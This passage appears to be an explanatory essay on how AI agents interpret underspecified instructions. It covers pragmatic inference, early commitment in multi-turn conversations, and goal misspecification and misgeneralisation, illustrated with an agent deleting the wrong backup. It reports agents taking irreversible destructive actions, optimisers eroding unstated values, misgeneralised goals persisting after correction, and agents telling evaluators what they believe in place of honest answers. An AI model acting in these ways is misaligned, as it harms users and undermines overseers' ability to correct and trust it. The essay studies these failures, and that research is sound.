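Most instructions to an agent describe something to do, so their possible readings are courses of action. Fried, Andreas and Klein's *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) was among the first papers to extend pragmatic reasoning to instructions with several steps. In its example, a speaker tells the listener to walk along a blue carpet and pass two objects. A long route and a short one both fit, but the long one ends at a sofa, and a speaker who wanted it could have said "go to the sofa". The short route is therefore the more likely meaning, and a program that reasoned this way stopped at the right place. Across the paper's tests, this reasoning raised listeners' accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

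A speaker's actions are evidence too. Someone who asks for a key while walking towards a red door probably wants the key to that door. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combined the two kinds of evidence in a system called CLIPS. It assumes that a person chooses a goal, works out a plan for both parties, carries out the person's own part and sometimes mentions a few of the planned steps aloud. CLIPS then reasons backwards from what it sees and hears:

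P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

The last factor is a language model's estimate of how likely the observed sentence is as a way of expressing particular steps of the plan. "Actions" here means only the person's actions. If CLIPS also counted its own actions, it might infer from having stood still so far that the person's plan never needed any help.

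CLIPS can act while still unsure of a person's goal, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain possible. In one test, a person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the gems the person might want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from Doors, Keys & Gems, a puzzle in which a person tries to reach one of four gems and keys open doors of the same colour. They also used 25 problems from VirtualHome, a simulated household with tasks such as setting a table. They compared the system with literal assistants, which used the instruction and the current scene but ignored the person's goal and earlier actions. When asked for "the red key" in a scene with several, one version chose at random and another chose the most efficient one to fetch.

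The figures below are precision (the share of the assistant's help that was right), then recall (the share of the right help that it gave). For the puzzle, the literal row shows results for the version that chose efficiently.

| Assistant | Doors, Keys & Gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Same method, words only | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Same method, actions only | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
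| Literal | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.70 |

The literal assistants' plans were also about one and a half times as long as CLIPS's. Some of their failures came from following an incomplete request exactly. In one problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS fetches both, while the literal assistants bring only the one requested.

In the puzzle, most of the improvement over literal reading came from inferring the plan behind the person's words, since the version that ignored the person's actions already did well. In the household, using the words alone led to a lot of unnecessary help, and taking the person's actions into account corrected this. For example, "Could you get the forks and knives?" doesn't specify a number, but the speaker has just put three plates on the table, which suggests that three of each are needed.

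On average, CLIPS gave the true goal in the puzzle a probability of 0.74, and 100 human participants gave it 0.67. However, the researchers designed the problems, and the simulated person who carried out the rest of each task planned much as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also cannot ask the person a question, and it has to consider every possible goal in turn, which is practical with four gems but not with everything an office worker might want.

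### When the usual inference stops working

Current language models make many such inferences without a separate program for them. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested whether models can also cancel an inference when it repeatedly turns out to be wrong for a particular speaker.

In one task, a model builds structures from coloured blocks by following written instructions. A speaker might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it, without giving the height of the yellow one. The natural inference is that it should also be three blocks high. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete and 12 leave out a colour or number. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when matching the previous stack gives the right answer. With the other, Literal Lisa, matching is right in only 4 of the 12 cases. After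 building each structure, the model sees what the speaker wanted.

In the first experiment, the models built each structure and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the second, they could ask one question per instruction. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

| Model | Made the usual inference: Pia / Lisa | Questions asked: Pia / Lisa | Accuracy when able to ask |
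|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% / 79% | 0.25 / 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% / 70% | 11.75 / 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% / 92.4% | 8.5 / 9.5 | 89.4% |

All three models usually filled the gaps in Pia's instructions correctly without any examples. With Lisa they often went on making the same inference despite the feedback, and Claude did so exactly as often as before. This alone doesn't show a failure, because the first experiment offered no way to ask, and an inference that is right a third of the time may still beat any other single guess. But the models should have become less confident. GPT's average confidence rating for incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's only 0.1. Ratings for complete instructions stayed high with both speakers, so the models were not just less confident about everything Lisa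 said.

The second experiment is more informative because the models could ask a question instead of guessing. A guess that is right with probability p scores 20p − 10 points on average, while a question followed by a correct structure scores 5, so asking is better only when p is below 3/4. The usual inference is always right with Pia, so asking lowers the score. With Lisa, that inference loses 3.3 points on average, and a model that has learned the pattern should ask about every gap.

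None of the models did this. Gemini asked about nearly every gap regardless of who was speaking, and Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia. GPT, whose confidence had fallen the most with Lisa, never asked her anything. When Bila and colleagues had the models compare the two speakers, all three wrongly said that Lisa left out more information. The speakers actually differed in how safely the models could infer what was missing.

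People adapted somewhat better. In an earlier study with the same instructions, participants who asked questions did so on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. The gap between people and the newest models may be smaller, because these figures leave out the half of participants who never asked and the models all date from 2025.

Mistakes in the task also did little harm, because the models saw the intended structure after each attempt and had many more attempts. An agent that deletes the wrong backup can learn something useful about the owner from the owner's reaction, but only after the file is gone.

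### Reading too literally and reading in too much

An agent can read an instruction too literally and miss what the speaker expected it to understand, like the assistant that brings one key when the person needs two. It can also read in too much and act on something the speaker never implied, like a model that copies the previous colour for Lisa. Efforts to correct the first error can encourage the second. For example, *PragReST* (2026) presents a method for training a model on its own reasoning about what speakers might have said instead, without human labels or a stronger model as teacher. The training shifts the model's preference from the literal to the intended interpretation. That should help it understand speakers like Pia, but could lead it to read too much into what speakers like Lisa say.

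The benefit of pragmatic reading also depends on the speaker. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had three language models, each seeing one side of a Lego structure, direct a fourth model that placed the blocks and could use a tool to compare possible moves. When GPT-4.1-mini gave the directions, prompting the builder to consider Grice's maxims raised the team's average progress from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points of the structure. When the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave them, progress went from 7.9 to 8.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that the newer model's directions already suited a literal listener.

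The study also found a case of reading too much into an instruction. When directors described their view inaccurately, a stronger builder more often found a legal move, but its moves were no more likely to be correct. A weaker builder more often failed outright, which made the problem visible.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) argues that when a robot learns what people want by watching them, wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is worse than wrongly assuming that they aren't. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. It sees a person take the pavement where the grass would have been just as convenient. If people who may use the grass choose either route at random, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3. If they always walk on the grass to teach the robot, it falls to 0. A robot that wrongly assumes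 the person is teaching will therefore be certain that grass is forbidden, even though the person's choice was only weak evidence of that.

Let H₀ be a person who simply acts and H₁ one who acts to teach, and let R₀ and R₁ be robots that respond as well as possible to each. If U is the payoff that person and robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and third inequalities hold because each robot is the best match for the kind of person it is designed for. The second holds because a person who teaches does at least as well with R₀ as one who doesn't. So a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. The proof covers any setting with a shared payoff, including assistance games, in which only the human knows the payoff.

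Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on paths that 60 people had taken across grids of safe and dangerous tiles. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, it did no better than the other robot even with people who had been trying to teach. Part of the reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of them.

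The result concerns demonstrations, and it doesn't support picking a red key at random. Milli and Dragan's "literal" robot also infers a goal from evidence, but it assumes less about how carefully people choose their signals. CLIPS did so well partly because its simulated partner cooperated in the way it assumed. Goodman and Frank distinguish the rational speaker that listeners imagine from real speakers, who are often egocentric and make mistakes. If an owner types "the old backup" in a hurry, without thinking about the label, the wording gives the agent no evidence for A.

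## The cost of committing to one reading too early

An agent that thinks the owner of the two backups probably means A still has to decide what to do, and it can let the less likely reading influence that decision.

### When the most likely reading recommends the worst action

Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 3/4, as in the Rational Speech Acts example. Permanently deleting the right file is worth +1 to the owner, and permanently deleting the wrong one is worth −20. Moving a file to the trash is worth +0.9 if it is the right file, since it still takes up space, and −0.5 if it is the wrong one, since the owner has to restore it. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected values are:

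- Delete A permanently: 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−20) = −4.25
- Move A to the trash: 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × (−0.5) = 0.55
- Do nothing: 0

An agent that has committed to A leaves out the −20 and the −0.5. It compares 1, 0.9 and 0 and chooses permanent deletion, the worst of the three options.

A somewhat better guess would not change this. With these payoffs, permanent deletion beats doing nothing only if the probability of A is above 95%, and beats using the trash only if it is above 99.5%. Using the trash beats doing nothing at 36% or above, so it is a sensible choice even when the wording doesn't indicate which reading is right. Asking the owner could be better still, depending on how disruptive the interruption would be.

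Commitment also stops the agent from learning. Under Bayes' rule, a reading with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence arrives. If the owner later mentions needing some photographs that exist only in A, the agent can switch to B if it still gives B a probability of 1/4, but not if it has ruled B out.

Early commitment does no harm if all the readings call for the same action. A travel agent needs the customer's passport details whether the flight goes to Heathrow or City Airport, and can ask for them before settling on an airport. Early commitment also does little harm if mistakes are easy to undo, like an email draft in the wrong tone. But a mistake gets harder to undo as other work builds on it, and somebody has to notice it in time. If an agent moves the wrong files to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, the owner can't restore them from there on day 31.

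### How optimisation enlarges a small omission

People usually mention only some of the things they care about. An agent that treats the list as complete has committed to a reading in which nothing else matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage this can do as the agent pursues the incomplete objective further.

In their model, the world has a number of attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the machine an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step, pushing this objective towards the highest value the resources allow.

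One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are harder to measure than revenue, and the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement.

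Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, that diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and that no amount can fall below 0. If the system treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | System's objective | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
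| Equal amounts | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Objective at its maximum | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while the designers' utility rises at first and then falls below where it started. A weak optimiser that reached only the third row would look like a success, but a stronger one with the same objective would leave the designers worse off than if they had never switched it on.

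Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources for something in the objective, and score higher. In the example, that minimum is 0, which limits the damage.

Their main theorem concerns cases where the damage has no limit. Choose any level of utility, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or below. This is true of every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it includes, if and only if the set

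{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u. Here U(s) is the person's utility in state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that the resources are sufficient for s. A compact set is closed and bounded, so the condition roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can produce this situation, because each further unit of revenue then adds less utility for the resources it uses.

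One remedy is for the machine to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and the system would use up the spare attention and stop at a utility of 19.5. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain for the designers. This is difficult because the machine has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the person can watch the results and update the objective at regular intervals, so that it always contains the attributes for which extra resources currently add the most utility. In the example these are the scarcest ones, so the designers could start with revenue and engagement and stop the system when all four amounts reach 5. This works only if the machine takes no more from the unmentioned attributes than it needs to increase the mentioned ones. A wasteful machine might ruin diversity for a tiny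 gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed protection would be to switch it off immediately. The person also has to react quickly relative to how fast the machine changes the world, and the machine must not interfere with the updates.

The two remedies work best together. If the person keeps updating the objective to include the attributes with the highest and lowest returns, and the machine can hold everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

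The theorem's assumptions often fail for everyday tasks. Many things that people leave out of a request do not compete with it for resources. An agent that renames some files, for example, gains nothing by damaging others. The theorem also assumes that the agent keeps optimising indefinitely, but an agent told to delete one backup stops once it has done so. Omitted attributes are assumed to get no weight, but language models meet many requirements that a prompt leaves out, and some agents, such as those using inverse reward design, treat a stated objective only as evidence of what its designers wanted. The theorem fits best where a system pursues one fixed measure for years and everything people value draws on the same scarce resource, as with recommendation systems and users' attention. Even there, it does not predict how soon the losses begin.

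### Answering before the details arrive

In a conversation, a model can often avoid committing early by waiting, because the user may supply the missing details in the next message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested whether models do wait. It split 600 complete instructions into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. After the first message, the model can either wait for these numbers or invent some and answer immediately.

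The study covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. When the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received it whole. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered scores by only about 5% compared with the whole instruction, so the rewording was not the main problem. With the pieces spread over several messages, scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, and the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

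In programming and arithmetic, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. The models that answered early did worse even though they had more chances, since a wrong answer did not end the conversation. The other four tasks couldn't be compared this way because models nearly always answered them straight away. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the instruction had arrived in pieces, perhaps because they still contained code for earlier assumptions.

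This comparison does not show that waiting would double a model's score. The models chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may have differed in other ways. All 15 models did better when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first, so differences between models don't explain the gap. But some problems may both prompt early guesses and be harder to solve. The gap may also be exaggerated because a correct answer ended the conversation, which means a successful first attempt always came in the final turn. If the fifths are based on the turns that actually took place, all of these successes fall in the last one.

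A better test is to change the model's early answers. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the user's messages from finished conversations on the same six kinds of task, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer, which should be better than the original if its earlier guesses had been misleading it.

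Removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation raised the average score only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 points out of 100. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to other programs but fell by 13.3 on programming, probably because the deleted replies included useful drafts. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same text. But in a check on 40 conversations with one small model, removing the earlier replies helped much more than generating the final answer again.

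*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) instead trained small models to wait. In the training conversations, a model put off its answer or asked for a missing detail until the user had supplied everything. On arithmetic problems revealed in pieces, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, but the model now tended to hold back too much. A second stage of training taught it to answer as it would if all the information had come in one message. This raised accuracy to 71.7%, about the same as the original model's score when it got everything in one message.

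This is more direct evidence that answering early hurts performance. However, the first stage also trained the model on correct final answers, so waiting may not account for the whole improvement. Four methods that involved no further training, such as instructing the model to wait until it had all the information, helped only slightly or made performance worse.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the early guess is a rational result of training. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model answers the question a typical user probably meant. The simulated users also never object to a wrong assumption, though many real users would. A tentative answer can even help users find out what they want. The harm comes when the model commits to its guess and keeps the assumptions behind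 its first answer after the user has supplied different details.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, giving them the pieces of each instruction in a logical order. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% with complete instructions and 48.5% when they arrived in pieces. Its score recovered to 72.6% when a second model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models alone cannot solve the problem, because the conversation does not contain enough information about what the user means. The early turns do lack information, but the simulated user has supplied all the details by the last turn, so missing information cannot explain why the final answer is wrong.

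When Li and colleagues gave models instructions in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, the smallest loss among the five models they tested. The much older GPT-4o lost 19.3 points. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops in accuracy of up to 65%. Training models to keep a short running memory instead of rereading the whole conversation reduced these drops substantially.

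*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) separately tested what happens when a user adds a detail, changes a detail, or moves on to a related task. The user did each of these twice in the conversations that tested it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right at the end.

| Task | All at once | Details added | Details changed | Task switched | All three |
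|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Searching for information | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repairs | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

Receiving details gradually lowered GPT-5.5's scores by only a few points, except in searches. The older GPT-5.1 also lost little on arithmetic, database queries and searches, but fell from 72% to 50% on software repairs. These results look much better than those of Liu and colleagues, but Tack and colleagues added details only twice, while the original test split instructions as finely as possible. Some of the differences between columns are also small given the number of tasks, which was only 50 in the software test.

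On arithmetic and database queries, models did worse when the user switched tasks than when the user added or changed details. After a switch, the model may still be working partly on the earlier goal. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details and 82% after two switches. Losing track of the goal was only part of the problem. Restating the correct current goal at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single complete request.

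### The cost of deciding too late

An agent can also wait too long to settle on a goal. A person setting a table gets no benefit from a helper that works out the goal only after the last plate is down. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the trade-off between committing early and waiting, using helpers that watch somebody act, infer the person's goal and join in without being instructed. A helper that infers the goal too late has little time left to help, while one that commits too early may carry things to the wrong place and have to start again.

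A helper can also fail by changing its guess too often to act on it. In one test, a simulated person on a grid wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper must work out which two. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had to respond without extended reasoning, did not speed the person up at all. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended.

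MindZero trains a language model to list several possible goals with a probability for each. Nobody tells the model the true goal during training. Its reward depends on how well the listed goals explain what the person did:

R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives goal i, and P(goalᵢ) is how plausible that goal is before anyone acts. The last term, an entropy bonus, is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals. Suppose the model lists two goals, and the evidence and prior together favour one of them by 3 to 1. The reward is then highest when the model gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, as Bayes' rule requires. Without the entropy bonus, the reward would be highest when the model gave the favoured goal a probability of 1, so training would reward committing to one goal.

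Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated household, where the helper might fetch plates for somebody laying a table. With the full method, Qwen3-4B, a small model, sped the person up by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. A version that produced only its single most likely goal gave a 10.3% speedup. Removing the entropy bonus, which encourages the model to keep its probability spread among several goals, cut the speedup to 5.2%, so listing several goals did not help without the bonus.

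On the grid, the training raised the speedup for a related model of the same size from 1.4% to 23.0%. The trained model's guesses improved steadily as the person acted, while the untrained models mostly guessed wrong until near the end, when little work remained.

In a further experiment, 12 people each completed four household tasks in the simulator. The trained helper sped them up by 19.7% and the untrained one by 2.6%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had none of this training, sped them up by 23.4%, but the difference between it and the trained helper could easily be due to chance. Gemini's guesses had been too unstable to help on the grid, so how long a helper should wait depends on the task as well as the model.

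## Misread instructions, misspecified goals and misgeneralised goals

An agent has deleted file B when its owner wanted file A deleted. The deletion alone does not show the cause, and each possible cause needs a different fix. The agent may have misunderstood the request or typed the wrong file name. Its designers may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or rewarded the right behaviour but still produced an agent that pursues something else.

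### Four ways to delete the wrong backup

An agent misreads an instruction when it picks the wrong meaning for a stated goal. Suppose the owner has deleted several archives this month, so the agent sensibly takes "the old backup" to mean file B, but the owner meant file A. This can happen without any flaw in how the agent interprets instructions, because if the evidence favours B by 3 to 1, B will still be the wrong file one time in four.

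Goal misspecification means that the objective a system optimises ranks outcomes differently from the intended goal, because somebody stated it or filled it in wrongly. Researchers mostly use the term for training objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines it as a training objective that does not accurately capture people's intentions or values, and names underspecification as a frequent cause. For example, a company might train a clean-up agent by rewarding it for the disk space it frees, and the agent would then delete B because it is the larger file.

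Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. Suppose the company rewards the agent only for deleting the file the user wants gone. In every training folder, that file happens to be labelled "archive", so the agent learns to delete whatever has that label. But the owner of this folder put the label on B, the backup worth keeping. The agent competently closes the programs using B, obtains the necessary permission and deletes the backup.

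An agent may also understand a goal but lack the skill to carry it out. For example, it may decide to delete A but confuse two long file paths and delete B. Better skills would prevent this error, but they can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that as a system gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

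These causes overlap, and a misreading always produces a misspecified objective. Once the agent has settled on B, it optimises for "B gone, A kept", which ranks the outcomes wrongly. The agent wrote this faulty objective itself by filling the gap in the request, whereas the designers wrote the one in the disk-space example. The agent's training may have been sound, leaving it disposed to do what the owner wants but mistaken about what that is. A misreading is goal misgeneralisation only when it comes from a rule that the agent learned under correct feedback and still applies competently where the rule no longer fits.

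To help separate the causes, we can check how the deletion would score under the training reward and what the agent does after the owner writes "I mean A". In every row of the table except the disk-space row, the training reward is for deleting the right file.

| Why the agent deleted B | Score under the training reward | After "I mean A" |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the request | Low | It deletes A |
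| Training rewarded freeing disk space | High | It may still delete B, which is larger |
| It learned to delete labeled files | Low | It may still delete B, which has the label |
| It confused two file paths | Low | It tries to delete A and may hit B again |

The scoring test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). A system with a misspecified reward does something unintended that scores highly on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward used to train it. The agent's response to the owner's correction is less conclusive, because an agent that has learned a rule about labels might still obey a plain correction. Moving the label from B to A in a copy of the folder would be more informative. If the agent's choice follows the label across many folders, regardless of what the users have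 written, it has learned the rule.

These failures need not be catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, losing B is detrimental, because the owner would have been better off without the agent. It is not catastrophic, because the agent did not undo much of the benefit that people's earlier work had built up.

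### Two goals, one set of rewards

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of misgeneralisation. The paper is about training systems to report their beliefs honestly, but its definitions apply to any goal.

Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other goal, and S the set of conditions that training covers. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a goal if no other policy has a higher expected score. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

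Opt(U, σ) = Opt(Ũ, σ) for every σ in S

where Opt(U, σ) is the set of policies that are optimal for U under condition σ. For the clean-up agent, U gives 1 point for deleting the file the user wants gone, and Ũ gives 1 point for deleting the file labeled "archive". If these are the same file in every training folder, the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies.

Ũ diverges substantially from U if, in some condition inside or outside training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores far below the best possible on U. The owner's folder is such a condition. The definition doesn't quantify "far below".

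An agent misgeneralises its goal if it is optimal for U under all the training conditions but, under some new conditions, is optimal for Ũ and scores far below the best possible on U.

The lemma that links these ideas applies to training methods that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If such a method trains an agent under conditions that are ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the agent may misgeneralise. This is because an agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U during training, so the feedback cannot exclude it.

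The lemma shows that correct feedback can't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, but it doesn't show how often the agent will learn a wrong one. It assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real methods have inductive biases, which are tendencies to settle on one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, and how often a wrong goal results depends on these biases.

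*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns Alice's taste in flights from only two past choices. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop, some of which were cheaper or left by day. Her real preferences have weights of −1 on price, −5 on each stop and −3 on flying at night, which explain both choices. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain them just as well, but they imply that she likes expensive flights and flying at night. An assistant that learns the second set books the worst flight on offer.

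Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, because it fits more than one goal. An instruction with two possible readings is underspecified in the same way. But an agent that notices a gap in an instruction can look for more information or ask, whereas ordinary training has no comparable step for asking which goal the designers meant.

### Early demonstrations

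Langosco and colleagues produced the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

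This behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that rates situations by how promising they are gave its highest ratings just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent went for the coin after further learning on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward information there.

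Shah and colleagues also found a case that nobody had designed to show the failure. An agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong order. In training, a partner program often walked the right route, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The researchers then substituted a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe every penalty. It still navigated well around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a loss of capability.

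A test of Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind, involved no further training. The model received ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and asks the user for each unknown value. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2 it asked, "What's 6?" The written instructions covered expressions with no unknowns and said to give the answer once all the values were known. But the samples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer", and the model's behaviour matched that rule instead.

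These systems are small or long superseded. The results show that the failure can happen, but not how often, since Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Could literal reading be a misgeneralised goal?

The wrong goals in these cases were a direction, a guide to follow and a habit of asking. Doing whatever the words literally pick out could be a wrong goal of the same kind. The argument has three premises:

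1. In training, the literal and intended readings of an instruction call for the same action, so they earn the same feedback.
2. The agent acquires the literal rule, which is to do what the words conventionally mean.
3. In deployment, the agent meets instructions whose literal and intended readings differ.

If all three are true and the owner misremembers which backup has the "archive" label, the agent will delete B despite clues that the owner means A. This will happen even though none of its training feedback was wrong.

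Whether the two readings earn the same feedback depends on the training tasks. According to *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers train tool-using agents almost exclusively with simulated users who state every detail clearly. With such users, an agent loses nothing by reading requests literally. But developers also train models on people's ratings of replies to everyday requests, and a rater would mark down a model that answered "Could you summarise this?" with only "Yes".

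The readings also earn different feedback if graders check only the requirements the instruction states, because the literal reading then scores at least as well as the intended one and takes less work. This would also produce agents that read instructions literally, but the cause would be misspecification. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result about honesty. If an agent can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes in training, every agent that is optimal for the training objective gives the answers the evaluator believes instead of its own honest ones.

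The premise about deployment has the best support. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that in 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. In the paper's main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. According to the logs, payments that time out have usually gone through, so if the agent builds only what the user asked for, the module will charge customers twice.

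The weakest premise is that the agent learns the literal rule. When two rules earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on the agent and its history. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choices more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, in one or two stages, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. By contrast, shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour.

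After the second stage, these agents also retained what they had learned in the first. If the two stages' goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Language models first learn to predict human writing, in which people mostly respond to what others mean. If early habits persist in these models as they did in the small maze agents, later training on precise instructions would have to overcome a habit of looking for the intended meaning, so the literal rule would not be the easier one to learn. This is only an analogy, but it fits the finding that current models often infer what a speaker has left out.

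Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for such inferences inside small open models. In the test messages, people shared something they had made, and an earlier sentence showed whether they wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon could predict which they wanted almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, including in the two models tested before any instruction training. Yet three of the six instruction-trained models often offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. A model can therefore pick up an intention from human text and fail to act on it, so pragmatic knowledge alone does not refute the argument.

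But the failure that Kwon found seems to come from the models' habit of offering help, and it is not a literal reading either, because a message announcing a finished birdhouse contains no request for feedback.

### Literalism or a habit of acting

An agent whose training tasks all end in a completed action could learn to act even when it doesn't know what the user means. This would look like literalism in some cases, but an agent told to delete "the old backup" when there are two can't choose between them by reading the instruction literally. If it deletes one anyway, it shows a habit of acting without knowing which one the user meant.

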